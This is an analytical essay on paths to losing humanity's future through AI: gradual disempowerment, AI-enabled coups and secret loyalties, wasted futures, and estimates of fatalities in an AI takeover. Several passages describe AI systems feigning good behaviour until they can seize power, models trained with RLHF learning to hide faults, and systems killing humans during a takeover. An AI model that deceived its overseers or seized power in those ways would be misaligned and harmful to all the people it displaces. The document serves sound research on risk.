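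Even if nobody took people's wealth, their share of the total might shrink because they spend money on living. Suppose people earn 5% a year on their wealth, and so do AI companies that have no human owners. The companies reinvest everything, while people spend part of their return, so their wealth grows by 3%. Human wealth then halves relative to the companies' wealth about every 36 years. This can happen only if some companies have no human owners, and Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A law requiring every company to be owned by humans would prevent this for as long as governments enforced it.

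Such a law would keep wealth in human hands without determining how many people shared it. Someone with no job and no investments could have an excellent adviser but almost no bargaining power. Property and aligned advisers make it less likely that humans as a whole will lose control, but most people could still lose it to the few who own the AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios from Kulveit and colleagues and from Kasirzadeh, objects that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt that advance while their votes still count. This is a reason to doubt that the loss of influence is inevitable, but it doesn't help if the decline becomes obvious only after voters have lost the power to reverse it.

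### Seizing power without needing followers

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to want power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if someone does. Rulers have always needed other people, and those people can refuse to help. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces. Soldiers may disobey an order to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. A ruler therefore has to avoid doing too much harm to the groups the soldiers come from.

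Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient machines reduce the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, because many will join a coup they expect to succeed and desert one they expect to fail, which is partly why coups that need thousands of people sometimes work. But needing fewer people still leaves fewer chances for someone to stop the plot.

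Governments would have ordinary reasons to make this change. Automated weapons could help them keep up with rival states, and AI administrators could be cheaper and faster than human ones. AI systems that remained under control also wouldn't build their own power bases or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Together with mass surveillance, they could let a government find and stop a protest movement before it became large enough to matter.

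Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could require AI systems in the government and the army to be loyal to them personally. A developer could give its systems secret loyalties that remain when other organisations use them. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

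Imagine a president whose army has replaced most of its soldiers with drones. The purchase was popular because a rival country was doing the same. The software accepts any correctly authorised order from the commander-in-chief and doesn't check whether the order is constitutional. After losing an election, the president orders the drones to surround parliament and the main television stations. The generals object, but the president can command the drones without them. AI systems identify the people most likely to organise resistance, and police drones arrest them that night.

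The AI in this scenario works as intended, and aligning it better with its operator would only make the coup more likely to succeed. One remedy would be to design military AI to put the law above any individual's orders, so that it would refuse to attack parliament no matter who gave the order. Someone would then have to write those limits and check that the developer had not added a secret exception for itself.

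The usual reply is that courts, opposition parties, other companies and foreign governments would also have AI, and could use it to detect and resist a coup. This argument is strong if the plotter is one company among several with similar technology. It is weaker if the plotter is a head of state, who already commands the armed forces, because an opposition party with equally intelligent AI would still lack the drones to defend parliament.

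A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use humans to keep those systems under control. If the systems were secretly misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. A successful human coup would therefore suggest that alignment had worked, since the systems took over a country and then handed it to the plotters. The commenter concludes that attempted coups mainly reduce the chance that neither AI nor a small group takes over, because they also make an AI takeover easier.

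If the coup succeeds and the AI stays loyal, there may be nobody left who can point out the ruler's mistakes and make him correct them. A free society has more ways to correct its mistakes, but it can still make some that almost nobody recognises.

### A free society that wastes most of its future

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easily a society could go wrong in this way. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this society might have achieved only a tiny fraction of what is worth achieving, even though many people would say it had achieved nearly all of it.

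Suppose this society also runs trillions of conscious digital minds, which do most of its work. The law treats them as software, so their owners may copy, alter or delete them at will. They don't suffer much, but their lives are far worse than they could be. Citizens benefit from this and have little reason to question it. Their AI advisers may have learned from biased training to reassure them that digital minds don't matter. If most minds are digital, most of the value this society could create depends on how it treats them, and it loses that value under a law that all its voters are happy with.

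Giving the digital minds full rights would also be risky on some moral views. They could multiply until they formed a large majority of voters and controlled how society was run. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

Similar disagreements arise over other choices:

- **What makes a life go well.** If only pleasant experience matters, the best future might be full of minds in constant bliss. If friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too, the same future would be close to worthless.
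- **How many people should exist.** If total welfare is what counts, a small population wastes most of the available resources, even if its members live superbly. Other views prefer a smaller population with better lives.
- **Who gets the resources of space.** The first settlers might permanently claim almost everything that humanity could ever reach. Dividing it equally could give large shares to people who have no use for them or use them harmfully.

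Today these disagreements often make little practical difference, because giving a poor person money or medicine is good on nearly every theory of welfare. They would matter far more to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds and decide what to do with whole galaxies.

History offers some evidence that people can overlook enormous moral errors. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with very different moral views regard the present as deeply flawed. Each year, someone concerned with animal welfare sees tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery, and an opponent of abortion sees over 70 million abortions. If any such view is right, most people today are living through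 a moral catastrophe without treating it as one.

### Why one error could be enough

A single flaw can destroy most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which looks like a good future, but their product is only 0.021, or about 2% of the maximum.

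Nearly all the loss comes from the score of 0.03. Raising that score to 0.90 would increase the product to 0.64, while raising the other five scores to 1 would increase the product only to 0.03. In this model, a society would gain almost nothing from improving what it already does well until it found its one serious mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each score is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five independent factors, the average score is 0.5 but the average product is 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Most of the achievable value therefore lies in a small number of unusually good futures.

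These figures only illustrate the argument, and they depend heavily on choices that nobody knows how to make. With twenty factors instead of five, the average product would be about one in a million, so the result depends on how finely morality is divided up. Correlation also matters, as it does for the chance of solving several problems at once. If the five scores were always identical, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent scores. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers is never negative.

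Multiplying the scores is open to dispute. If the six scores in the example were averaged with equal weight, the future would keep 78% of its value despite the serious error. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by comparing a future to a person's life. Someone with good relationships, work and finances may still have a much worse life than the best available because of severe depression or chronic pain. This suggests that one bad factor can make the others worth less. But they claim only that such a life might be closer to an average life than to an exceptionally good one, which is a much smaller loss than 98%.

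*No Easy Eutopia* also sets aside the possibility that people will deliberately look for the best future. It compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island, and argues that the island is so small that a ship is unlikely to reach it by accident. A crew with good navigation might still find it. Similarly, a society that took moral questions seriously might discover its error about digital minds, unless earlier generations had already made their decision permanent.

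### The reply from diminishing returns

A future has 10% of the possible value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The best feasible future here means how well things would go for humanity in about the luckiest 1 in 10,000 cases. If the common-sense utopia has less than half that value, then a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the utopia.

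Many people would find that hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone could think the gamble better and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. A small fraction of the best possible value can also still be large, and one of them says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that it would be a mistake to imagine such futures as barren or hollow.

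Someone who rejects the gamble may think that good things have diminishing returns. On that view, a first flourishing civilisation would be enormously valuable, a second would add less, and the billionth would add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as possible, and "fussy" if it counts only a few.

The table compares two ways of valuing the same futures. It assumes that the best feasible future contains as much good as a billion common-sense utopias, which is plausible if humanity could settle a galaxy. On the linear view, twice as much good is twice as valuable. On the diminishing view, a future with as much good as x utopias has a value of x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows.

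| Amount of good in the future | Share of the best value, linear view | Share of the best value, diminishing view |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 0.0000001% | 50% |
| Nine common-sense utopias | 0.0000009% | 90% |
| A million, because an error wastes 99.9% of the best future | 0.1% | More than 99.99% |
| A billion, the best feasible future | 100% | 100% |

On the linear view, the common-sense utopia wastes practically everything, while the diminishing view implies that it achieves half of what is possible and that even an error that wastes 99.9% of the best future hardly matters.

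Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that many views with diminishing returns behave like the linear view in practice. Suppose returns diminish with the total amount of good in the universe, which may contain countless other civilisations. If these already provide as much good as a trillion common-sense utopias, the first utopia that humanity adds is worth almost exactly as much as the billionth, because a billion more utopias would increase the total by only 0.1%. By the formula in the table, one utopia would then have only about a billionth of the value of the best human future, as on the linear view.

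This answer doesn't work against someone who applies diminishing returns only to what humanity achieves. On that view, the first flourishing human civilisation is worth a great deal however many others exist elsewhere. But then, oddly, the value of a good life would depend on whether the other good lives in the universe were human achievements.

Suffering is another reason why diminishing returns might not make a near-best future easy to reach. Few people would say that the billionth victim of torture matters less than the first. If happiness has diminishing returns but suffering does not, enlarging a good civilisation adds less and less value, while any suffering within it counts in full. A galaxy in which 99.9% of minds flourish and 0.1% live in misery could then be worse than the common-sense utopia, or even worse than extinction.

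## How likely is extinction compared with the other outcomes?

A lasting dictatorship, a slow loss of influence and a wasted future would all leave people alive, and an AI takeover might too. Comparing these outcomes with extinction requires estimating how likely a takeover would be to kill everyone and how likely humanity is to lose most of its future in some other way. Researchers have argued about the first probability in detail but have hardly tried to estimate the second. Both are guesses, since no AI system has ever taken over.

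### How many people would die in a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one of the most detailed estimates. Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing every human to die within 300 years. He expects it to kill about 50% of the people alive at the time, on average. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

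Industrial growth contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate. Like MIRI, he expects it to kill humans as a side effect, perhaps because factories boil the oceans, unless the AI systems have some reason to keep them alive. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they have at least a slight reason, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The chance that they have a reason and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for a 30% chance that AI systems care about humans a good deal, and for the possibility that they don't want rapid growth at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

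AI systems might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that it would amount to killing them. Humans are prominent in training data, so a system could acquire strange desires about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its desires would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of living humans.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. An AI too weak to ignore human resistance might start a pandemic, and other AI systems might kill many people in failed attempts to gain power.

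| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's other figure for the same cause |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A desire to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average, if growth does not cause extinction |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If they are instead separate dangers that humanity has to survive, the chance of surviving all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, so the chance of extinction is about 22%. Both results are close to his 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 percentage points, and brings the average share of people who die to about 50%.

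His estimates have changed. In an earlier discussion, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to 20%. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he then raised his estimate for industrial growth from 15% to about 25%. If his estimates for the other two causes stayed the same, the chance of extinction would rise to about 32%. He made these changes without new evidence about takeovers, so his 25% estimate for extinction could easily have been 20% or 33%.

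### What would it cost an AI to spare humanity?

Greenblatt's result depends mostly on the 85%, which depends on how little AI systems would have to give up to keep people alive. He imagines them expanding at full speed until they have enough factories to build shelters, then moving everyone inside and continuing to expand. He expects this to delay them by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year.

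An AI that wants to settle the universe would lose resources mainly through the delay. Galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but this takes billions of years, so Greenblatt calculates that with a delay this short, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than building shelters, though he still estimates the share at around a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take a trillionth.

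Paul Christiano, who wrote the account of a slow AI catastrophe, made a similar argument in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they probably don't believe in. Christiano thinks an advanced AI would have to be strangely single-minded to give nothing to the civilisation that created it.

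An AI might also spare humans because it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. More speculatively, it might engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his optimism to these kinds of trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences.

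An AI with a slight reason to spare people might still not do so. It might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might never get round to such a small task, much as large organisations neglect easy tasks that nobody prioritises. Several AI systems might also be racing one another, and Christiano considers conflict between them the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would gain the systems almost nothing collectively, but it could decide a war between two of them.

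The most serious objection is that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still devote no resources to them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer one more galaxy to humanity's survival. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

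Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of what it has no matter what else it could do with that share. Humans often care in this way. Even people who want to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill an entire alien civilisation to gain another galaxy. His critics accept that humans behave like this but see no reason why a superintelligence should. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that AI systems would care this much without getting anything in return.

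Soares is more pessimistic and thinks that getting a fully capable AI to care even slightly about humans, after it has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Another critic of Greenblatt's post put the chance of any such caring, including the effects of trade, at no more than 10–15%. The next table changes only this number and keeps Greenblatt's 20% chance that a slight reason is not enough. It omits his later adjustments for AI systems that care a lot or don't want rapid growth.

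| Chance that AI systems have a slight reason to spare humans | Chance that the reason exists and is enough | Chance that humans lack this protection |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, Greenblatt's estimate | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 12.5%, the middle of the critic's range | 10% | 90% |

People who agree about everything else can therefore reach almost opposite conclusions if they disagree about the psychology of a kind of mind that doesn't exist yet. Today's language models often express concern for humans, which is some evidence for Greenblatt's side. But it doesn't show what a much more capable system would do once it no longer needed human approval.

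### Would a takeover kill nearly everyone or almost no one?

John Clark Levin expects a takeover to be much deadlier, with about 89% of people dying on average. He thinks people would fight rather than wait in shelters while the oceans boiled, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that armies and hospitals can keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compares this with airliner accidents, where intermediate results are rare because most accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that an AI might behave irrationally and destroy humanity even if that badly harmed the AI itself.

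These arguments give good reason to doubt that an AI would kill about half of humanity and then stop. They are weaker evidence that most takeovers would kill everyone. Greenblatt's 50% is an average over many possible takeovers, and an equal chance of no deaths or extinction would give the same average.

The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin's overall forecast is a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If only the cases with more than 1% dead count as takeovers, and half of humanity dies on average in the intermediate cases, the average share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If those made up 20 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/57, or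 about 58%.

People also disagree about whether such bloodless takeovers are plausible. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Several commenters reply that coup leaders want living subjects and foreign customers, whereas an AI with robots would need neither. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would also face the risk that people might launch missiles or build a rival, and might decide that releasing an engineered virus was the safest response. Greenblatt answers that mass killing would be risky for an AI that could gain power gradually, because it could provoke a stronger response while humans could still resist. Once the AI could kill everyone without risk, doing so might add little to its security.

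Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, for reasons they give in their book. They disagree with Greenblatt partly about what survival means. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he would not count humanity as alive if an AI replaced it with an "optimized" imitation that suited the AI's tastes better. He also said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about these possibilities because he cared mainly about who would shape the rest of the universe.

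William MacAskill thinks the human species would probably survive if AI disempowered humanity. He puts the chance that humans would still exist after 2100 in that case at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He estimates that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and a much smaller population would use less. It would be enough for a few AI systems to have a reason to keep some people alive. They might feel something like nostalgia, want human subjects for experiments, or have made promises to humans who helped them.

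MacAskill's estimate is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Greenblatt excludes cases where AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly honour the deals. MacAskill considers human disempowerment in general, and he thinks people would feel fairly comfortable with most versions of it. Gentler takeovers should leave more survivors. MacAskill's forecast also ends in 2100, while Greenblatt allows 300 years for people to die out.

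### What do past events suggest?

Another approach starts from history instead of the psychology of an imagined AI. A reference class is a group of past events that resemble a new one closely enough to suggest how it might turn out. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work better than people. He looked for evidence on how likely humans are to go extinct and what share of human resources AI might come to control.

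The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period. The weights reflect his own judgement of how informative each example is.

| Reference class | Figure related to extinction | Figure related to control |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% of other species go extinct | It captures 6.0% of their resources |
| Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% chance of human extinction | None |
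| Governments and corporations | None | They control 20% of resources |
| Earlier major or threatening inventions | 3.9% chance of extinction | 13.7% chance of transforming society |
| AI systems that existed by 2023 | 0.07% chance of extinction | 30.5% of the economy |

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and obtained average chances of extinction by 2070 of 0.03% to 4%. His averages for AI control of human resources were 16% to 26%. He suggested that the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges.

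The figure for inventions shows how much such results depend on the method. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so dividing extinctions by inventions would give zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that in effect adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. This puts the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction at 0.5/8, or about 6%, if there have been seven so far, and at 0.5/81, or about 0.6%, if there have been eighty. The estimate therefore depends heavily on choices such as whether to count nuclear weapons as one invention or several. The lack of past extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record one.

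The figures for control are hard to interpret for a different reason, because they are mostly shares of resources, not chances of losing control. In Freitas-Groff's average, governments and corporations control a fifth of resources, but people run these institutions. AI systems could likewise manage a quarter of the economy for their human owners. He recognises that what he calls takeover could even be good for humanity.

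His exercise was admittedly rough and predates most of the progress that has made people worry about AI agents, but it shows that few historical comparisons make extinction the expected result. The most alarming comparison is with animals that met humans, including large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. His estimates of the share of species lost in this group ranged from zero to 67%. Greenblatt and his critics disagree, roughly, about whether AI is more like a new species or a new invention.

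### What can surveys show?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. A year before that survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

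The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the results don't show which is more likely. If every such catastrophe were a takeover and Greenblatt's estimate of deaths were right, an answer of 10% would imply 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for disempowerment with survivors. The researchers did not give that split themselves.

The answers also vary widely. Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. The organisers think the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

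The same survey asked separately how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69% and 72% said the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Concern depends on severity as well as probability, and someone might worry about authoritarian control that is widespread but not permanent, so these figures don't show that researchers consider a dictatorship more likely than an AI takeover.

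Estimates also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. These people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their question also combined the two outcomes.

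Some studies do separate the dangers, but they cover much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, which is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, or a financial loss of $100 billion.

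Forecasts about democracy have a similar limitation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This would be a loss without extinction, and it would become an existential catastrophe only if the new regimes, or others like them, spread and lasted.

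In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers more directly about separate scenarios for an existential catastrophe, including takeover by a superintelligence, war and misuse. The researchers answered before ChatGPT and the current arguments about power concentration. The scenarios were also separated by cause, not by how many people survived, and a war or a takeover could leave anything from no survivors to billions.

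Individual experts sometimes give a figure for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If a takeover were the only route to extinction and killed everyone 25% of the time, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover. Hubinger may well think that takeovers are deadlier than Greenblatt does, but one number from each person is not enough to tell.

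### Extinction of what, and loss of what?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any assessment has to specify which final outcome it concerns and how long that outcome must last. The same future can count as extinction under one definition and as survival under another:

| What happens | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Does the AI Impacts question cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
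| AI systems kill every human and settle the galaxy | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems keep a few thousand people in a shelter for good | No, though Levin groups it with extinction | No | Yes |
| AI systems copy everyone's mind onto computers without asking, and the bodies die | No for MacAskill; for Greenblatt, only if people would object on reflection | No | Unclear |
| An engineered pandemic kills every human, and no intelligent life evolves again | Yes | Yes, if no AI civilisation survives either | Yes, if AI helped cause it |
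| A dictator rules everyone else permanently | No | No | Unclear, since a human is still in charge |
| A free society wastes most of its potential | No | No | No |

MacAskill puts the chance of total extinction by 2100, meaning an event that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, at under 1%. This is because he expects a misaligned AI to spread to the stars itself, and another capable species to evolve if a pandemic killed all humans. He gives a more than 50% chance to an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He accepts that the chance is lower for events whose effects people could predict, but still thinks such events are more likely than total extinction.

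MacAskill stated these probabilities without deriving them, and they are for different kinds of event. An event that prevents all future life would destroy all of the future's value, whereas one that "meaningfully affects" the future might change its value only slightly, or even improve it. If total extinction has a 1% chance, a harmful event with a 50% chance causes a greater expected loss only if it would destroy more than 2% of the future's value. MacAskill thinks the losses could be far greater than 2%, but this depends on the disputed arguments about how easily a future can fall short.

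The low figure for total extinction also depends on counting AI as life. If the AI systems that replaced humans had no feelings and created no other beings that did, their takeover would count as extinction under Hilary Greaves's definition, even if they filled the galaxy with machines. People who put the chance of total extinction below 1% could then put the chance of extinction in Greaves's sense at 10% or more without changing their predictions about what will happen.

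The claim that "losses without extinction are more likely" depends partly on how often an AI takeover would kill everyone. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% and nothing else could cause extinction. Greenblatt's estimate then gives a 5% chance of human extinction and a 15% chance of a takeover with survivors, so losses without extinction are three times as likely even before counting dictatorships or wasted futures. If takeovers instead kill everyone 90% of the time, the chance of extinction is 18% and the chance of a takeover with survivors is only 2%. Dictatorships, gradual disempowerment and wasted futures would then have to add more than 16 percentage points for losses without extinction to be more likely.

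Outcomes other than extinction could easily account for the extra 16 points on the linear view of value, if any future worth less than half of the best feasible one counts as a loss. On the diminishing view, those points would have to come mainly from lasting tyranny, disempowerment or widespread suffering. Nobody has carefully estimated how likely those are to become permanent.

The claim is therefore strong if it refers to total extinction and AI counts as life. It is plausible but much less secure for human extinction, where it depends on either AI systems caring a little about humans, as Greenblatt expects, or a demanding standard for what counts as a good future. Someone who rejects both could reasonably think human extinction is the most likely way to lose the future.

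## Which dangers are noticed and fixed in time?

The chance of each outcome depends partly on whether governments and companies see the danger early and act to prevent it. Humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, as Toby Ord points out, but it may be able to learn from the smaller failures that come first. The evidence on this is mostly argument, but there were some real cases in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and companies then held back some of their own work.

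### Four conditions for self-correction

A problem corrects itself only if its harm becomes visible early, people can trace that harm to AI, and those it harms or frightens have the power and enough time to do something about it.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends doses that are too high, and patients fall ill within days. Doctors compare the records and find that every patient had followed the chatbot's advice. The patients can sue, the hospital can switch to another product, and the developer can withdraw the chatbot overnight. All this can happen even if nobody had worried about AI safety beforehand. But if the advice shortened patients' lives by a few months, doctors might never suspect the chatbot.

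The table applies the conditions to the six outcomes. Its entries are judgements based on the scenarios described so far. The two kinds of AI takeover share a row because they might look the same until the AI systems had won.

| Outcome | Is there early, visible harm? | Can people trace it to AI? | Do those harmed or frightened have power? | Is there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death through misuse of AI | Perhaps, if smaller attacks come first | Not easily, since a pathogen doesn't reveal who designed it | Yes | Little after a release |
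| AI takeover, with or without human survivors | Yes, if weaker systems misbehave openly | Usually | Yes, until the takeover | Depends on how fast AI improves |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, though incomes may rise first | Only with difficulty | Yes at first, then less and less | Years, but with shrinking influence |
| Power concentration | Partly, though each step may have an ordinary justification | Yes, for steps taken openly | Less, if the plotters run the government | Little once a coup begins |
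| Human-led future of low value | Hardly any that voters would notice | No | No, if the victims are digital minds without rights | Plenty, unless the mistake becomes permanent |

An AI takeover would threaten presidents and chief executives along with everyone else, so the most powerful people have reason to prevent it. But the danger may be hard to notice in time. MIRI expects a capable system to behave well until it has a real opportunity to seize power. If so, developers who correct all the misbehaviour they can see might be left with systems that misbehave only when nobody can tell.

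People may never recognize gradual disempowerment while they still have the power to fix it, because rising incomes could hide the problem. Later, they might blame the harm on foreign trade or a bad government.

A society that mistreats its digital minds could have centuries to change its laws, but hardly any voters would want to. This danger meets only the condition about time, and it fails even that if an early decision makes the mistake permanent.

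### Legible and illegible problems

People can also fail to act because they don't understand a problem. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai thinks leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see that a problem remains unsolved, but may release it if they can't see the problem. He accepts that legibility is a matter of degree and uses two categories for simplicity.

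The most legible problems are those that already hold up releases. Most AI companies wouldn't release a system that announced a desire to exterminate humanity or helped terrorists build biological weapons on request. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because readers who couldn't see why a problem mattered would dismiss it. So many people asked for examples that he published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, which includes these:

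- **Morality.** Human moral beliefs may often result from competition for status, which amplifies random parts of what people value. An AI that faithfully served those beliefs could produce frightening results.
- **Unfamiliar situations.** AI systems can fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Human judgement may fail in the same way when AI changes the world.
- **Coordination.** Advanced AI systems may coordinate so well that large organisations keep outcompeting smaller ones, until a few hold most of the resources and power.
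- **Defence.** Attacking may be easier than defending, which would reduce the value of developing defensive technologies first.

Dai concludes that solving a legible problem may achieve little or even do harm, because it removes a reason for leaders to wait. The AI then arrives sooner, and researchers have less time for the illegible problems.

Suppose a good outcome requires solving one legible problem and one illegible problem before releasing an AI. The legible problem will take ten years, or six if more researchers join. People have a 5% chance of solving the illegible one in any year. Leaders will release the AI as soon as the legible problem is solved. Without the extra researchers, they release it after ten years, and the chance that someone has solved the illegible problem by then is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. With the extra researchers, they release it after six years and the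 chance is 26%, so solving the legible problem faster makes a good outcome less likely.

If an illegible problem were made legible, leaders would wait for a solution. Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it, and better than working on a solution that leaders might never use because they don't see the need for it. He thinks that once a problem becomes legible, researchers should consider moving to those that are still illegible.

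He applies the same reasoning to MIRI, which he thinks focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would no longer see a reason to hold AI back, and the other problems would remain.

One commenter worried less about lost time than about work on legible problems making illegible ones worse. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A model trained this way could learn to hide faults that people would otherwise notice.

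### Would leaders really wait?

Dai's conclusion depends on leaders holding back an AI with obvious problems, and several commenters doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" incident. Another expected that competition would make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

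If leaders in the numerical example released the AI after six years whatever happened, the extra researchers would raise the chance of a good outcome from zero to 26%, because the legible problem would still be unsolved without them.

| What leaders do | Chance of a good outcome without the extra researchers | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until someone solves the legible problem | 40% | 26% |
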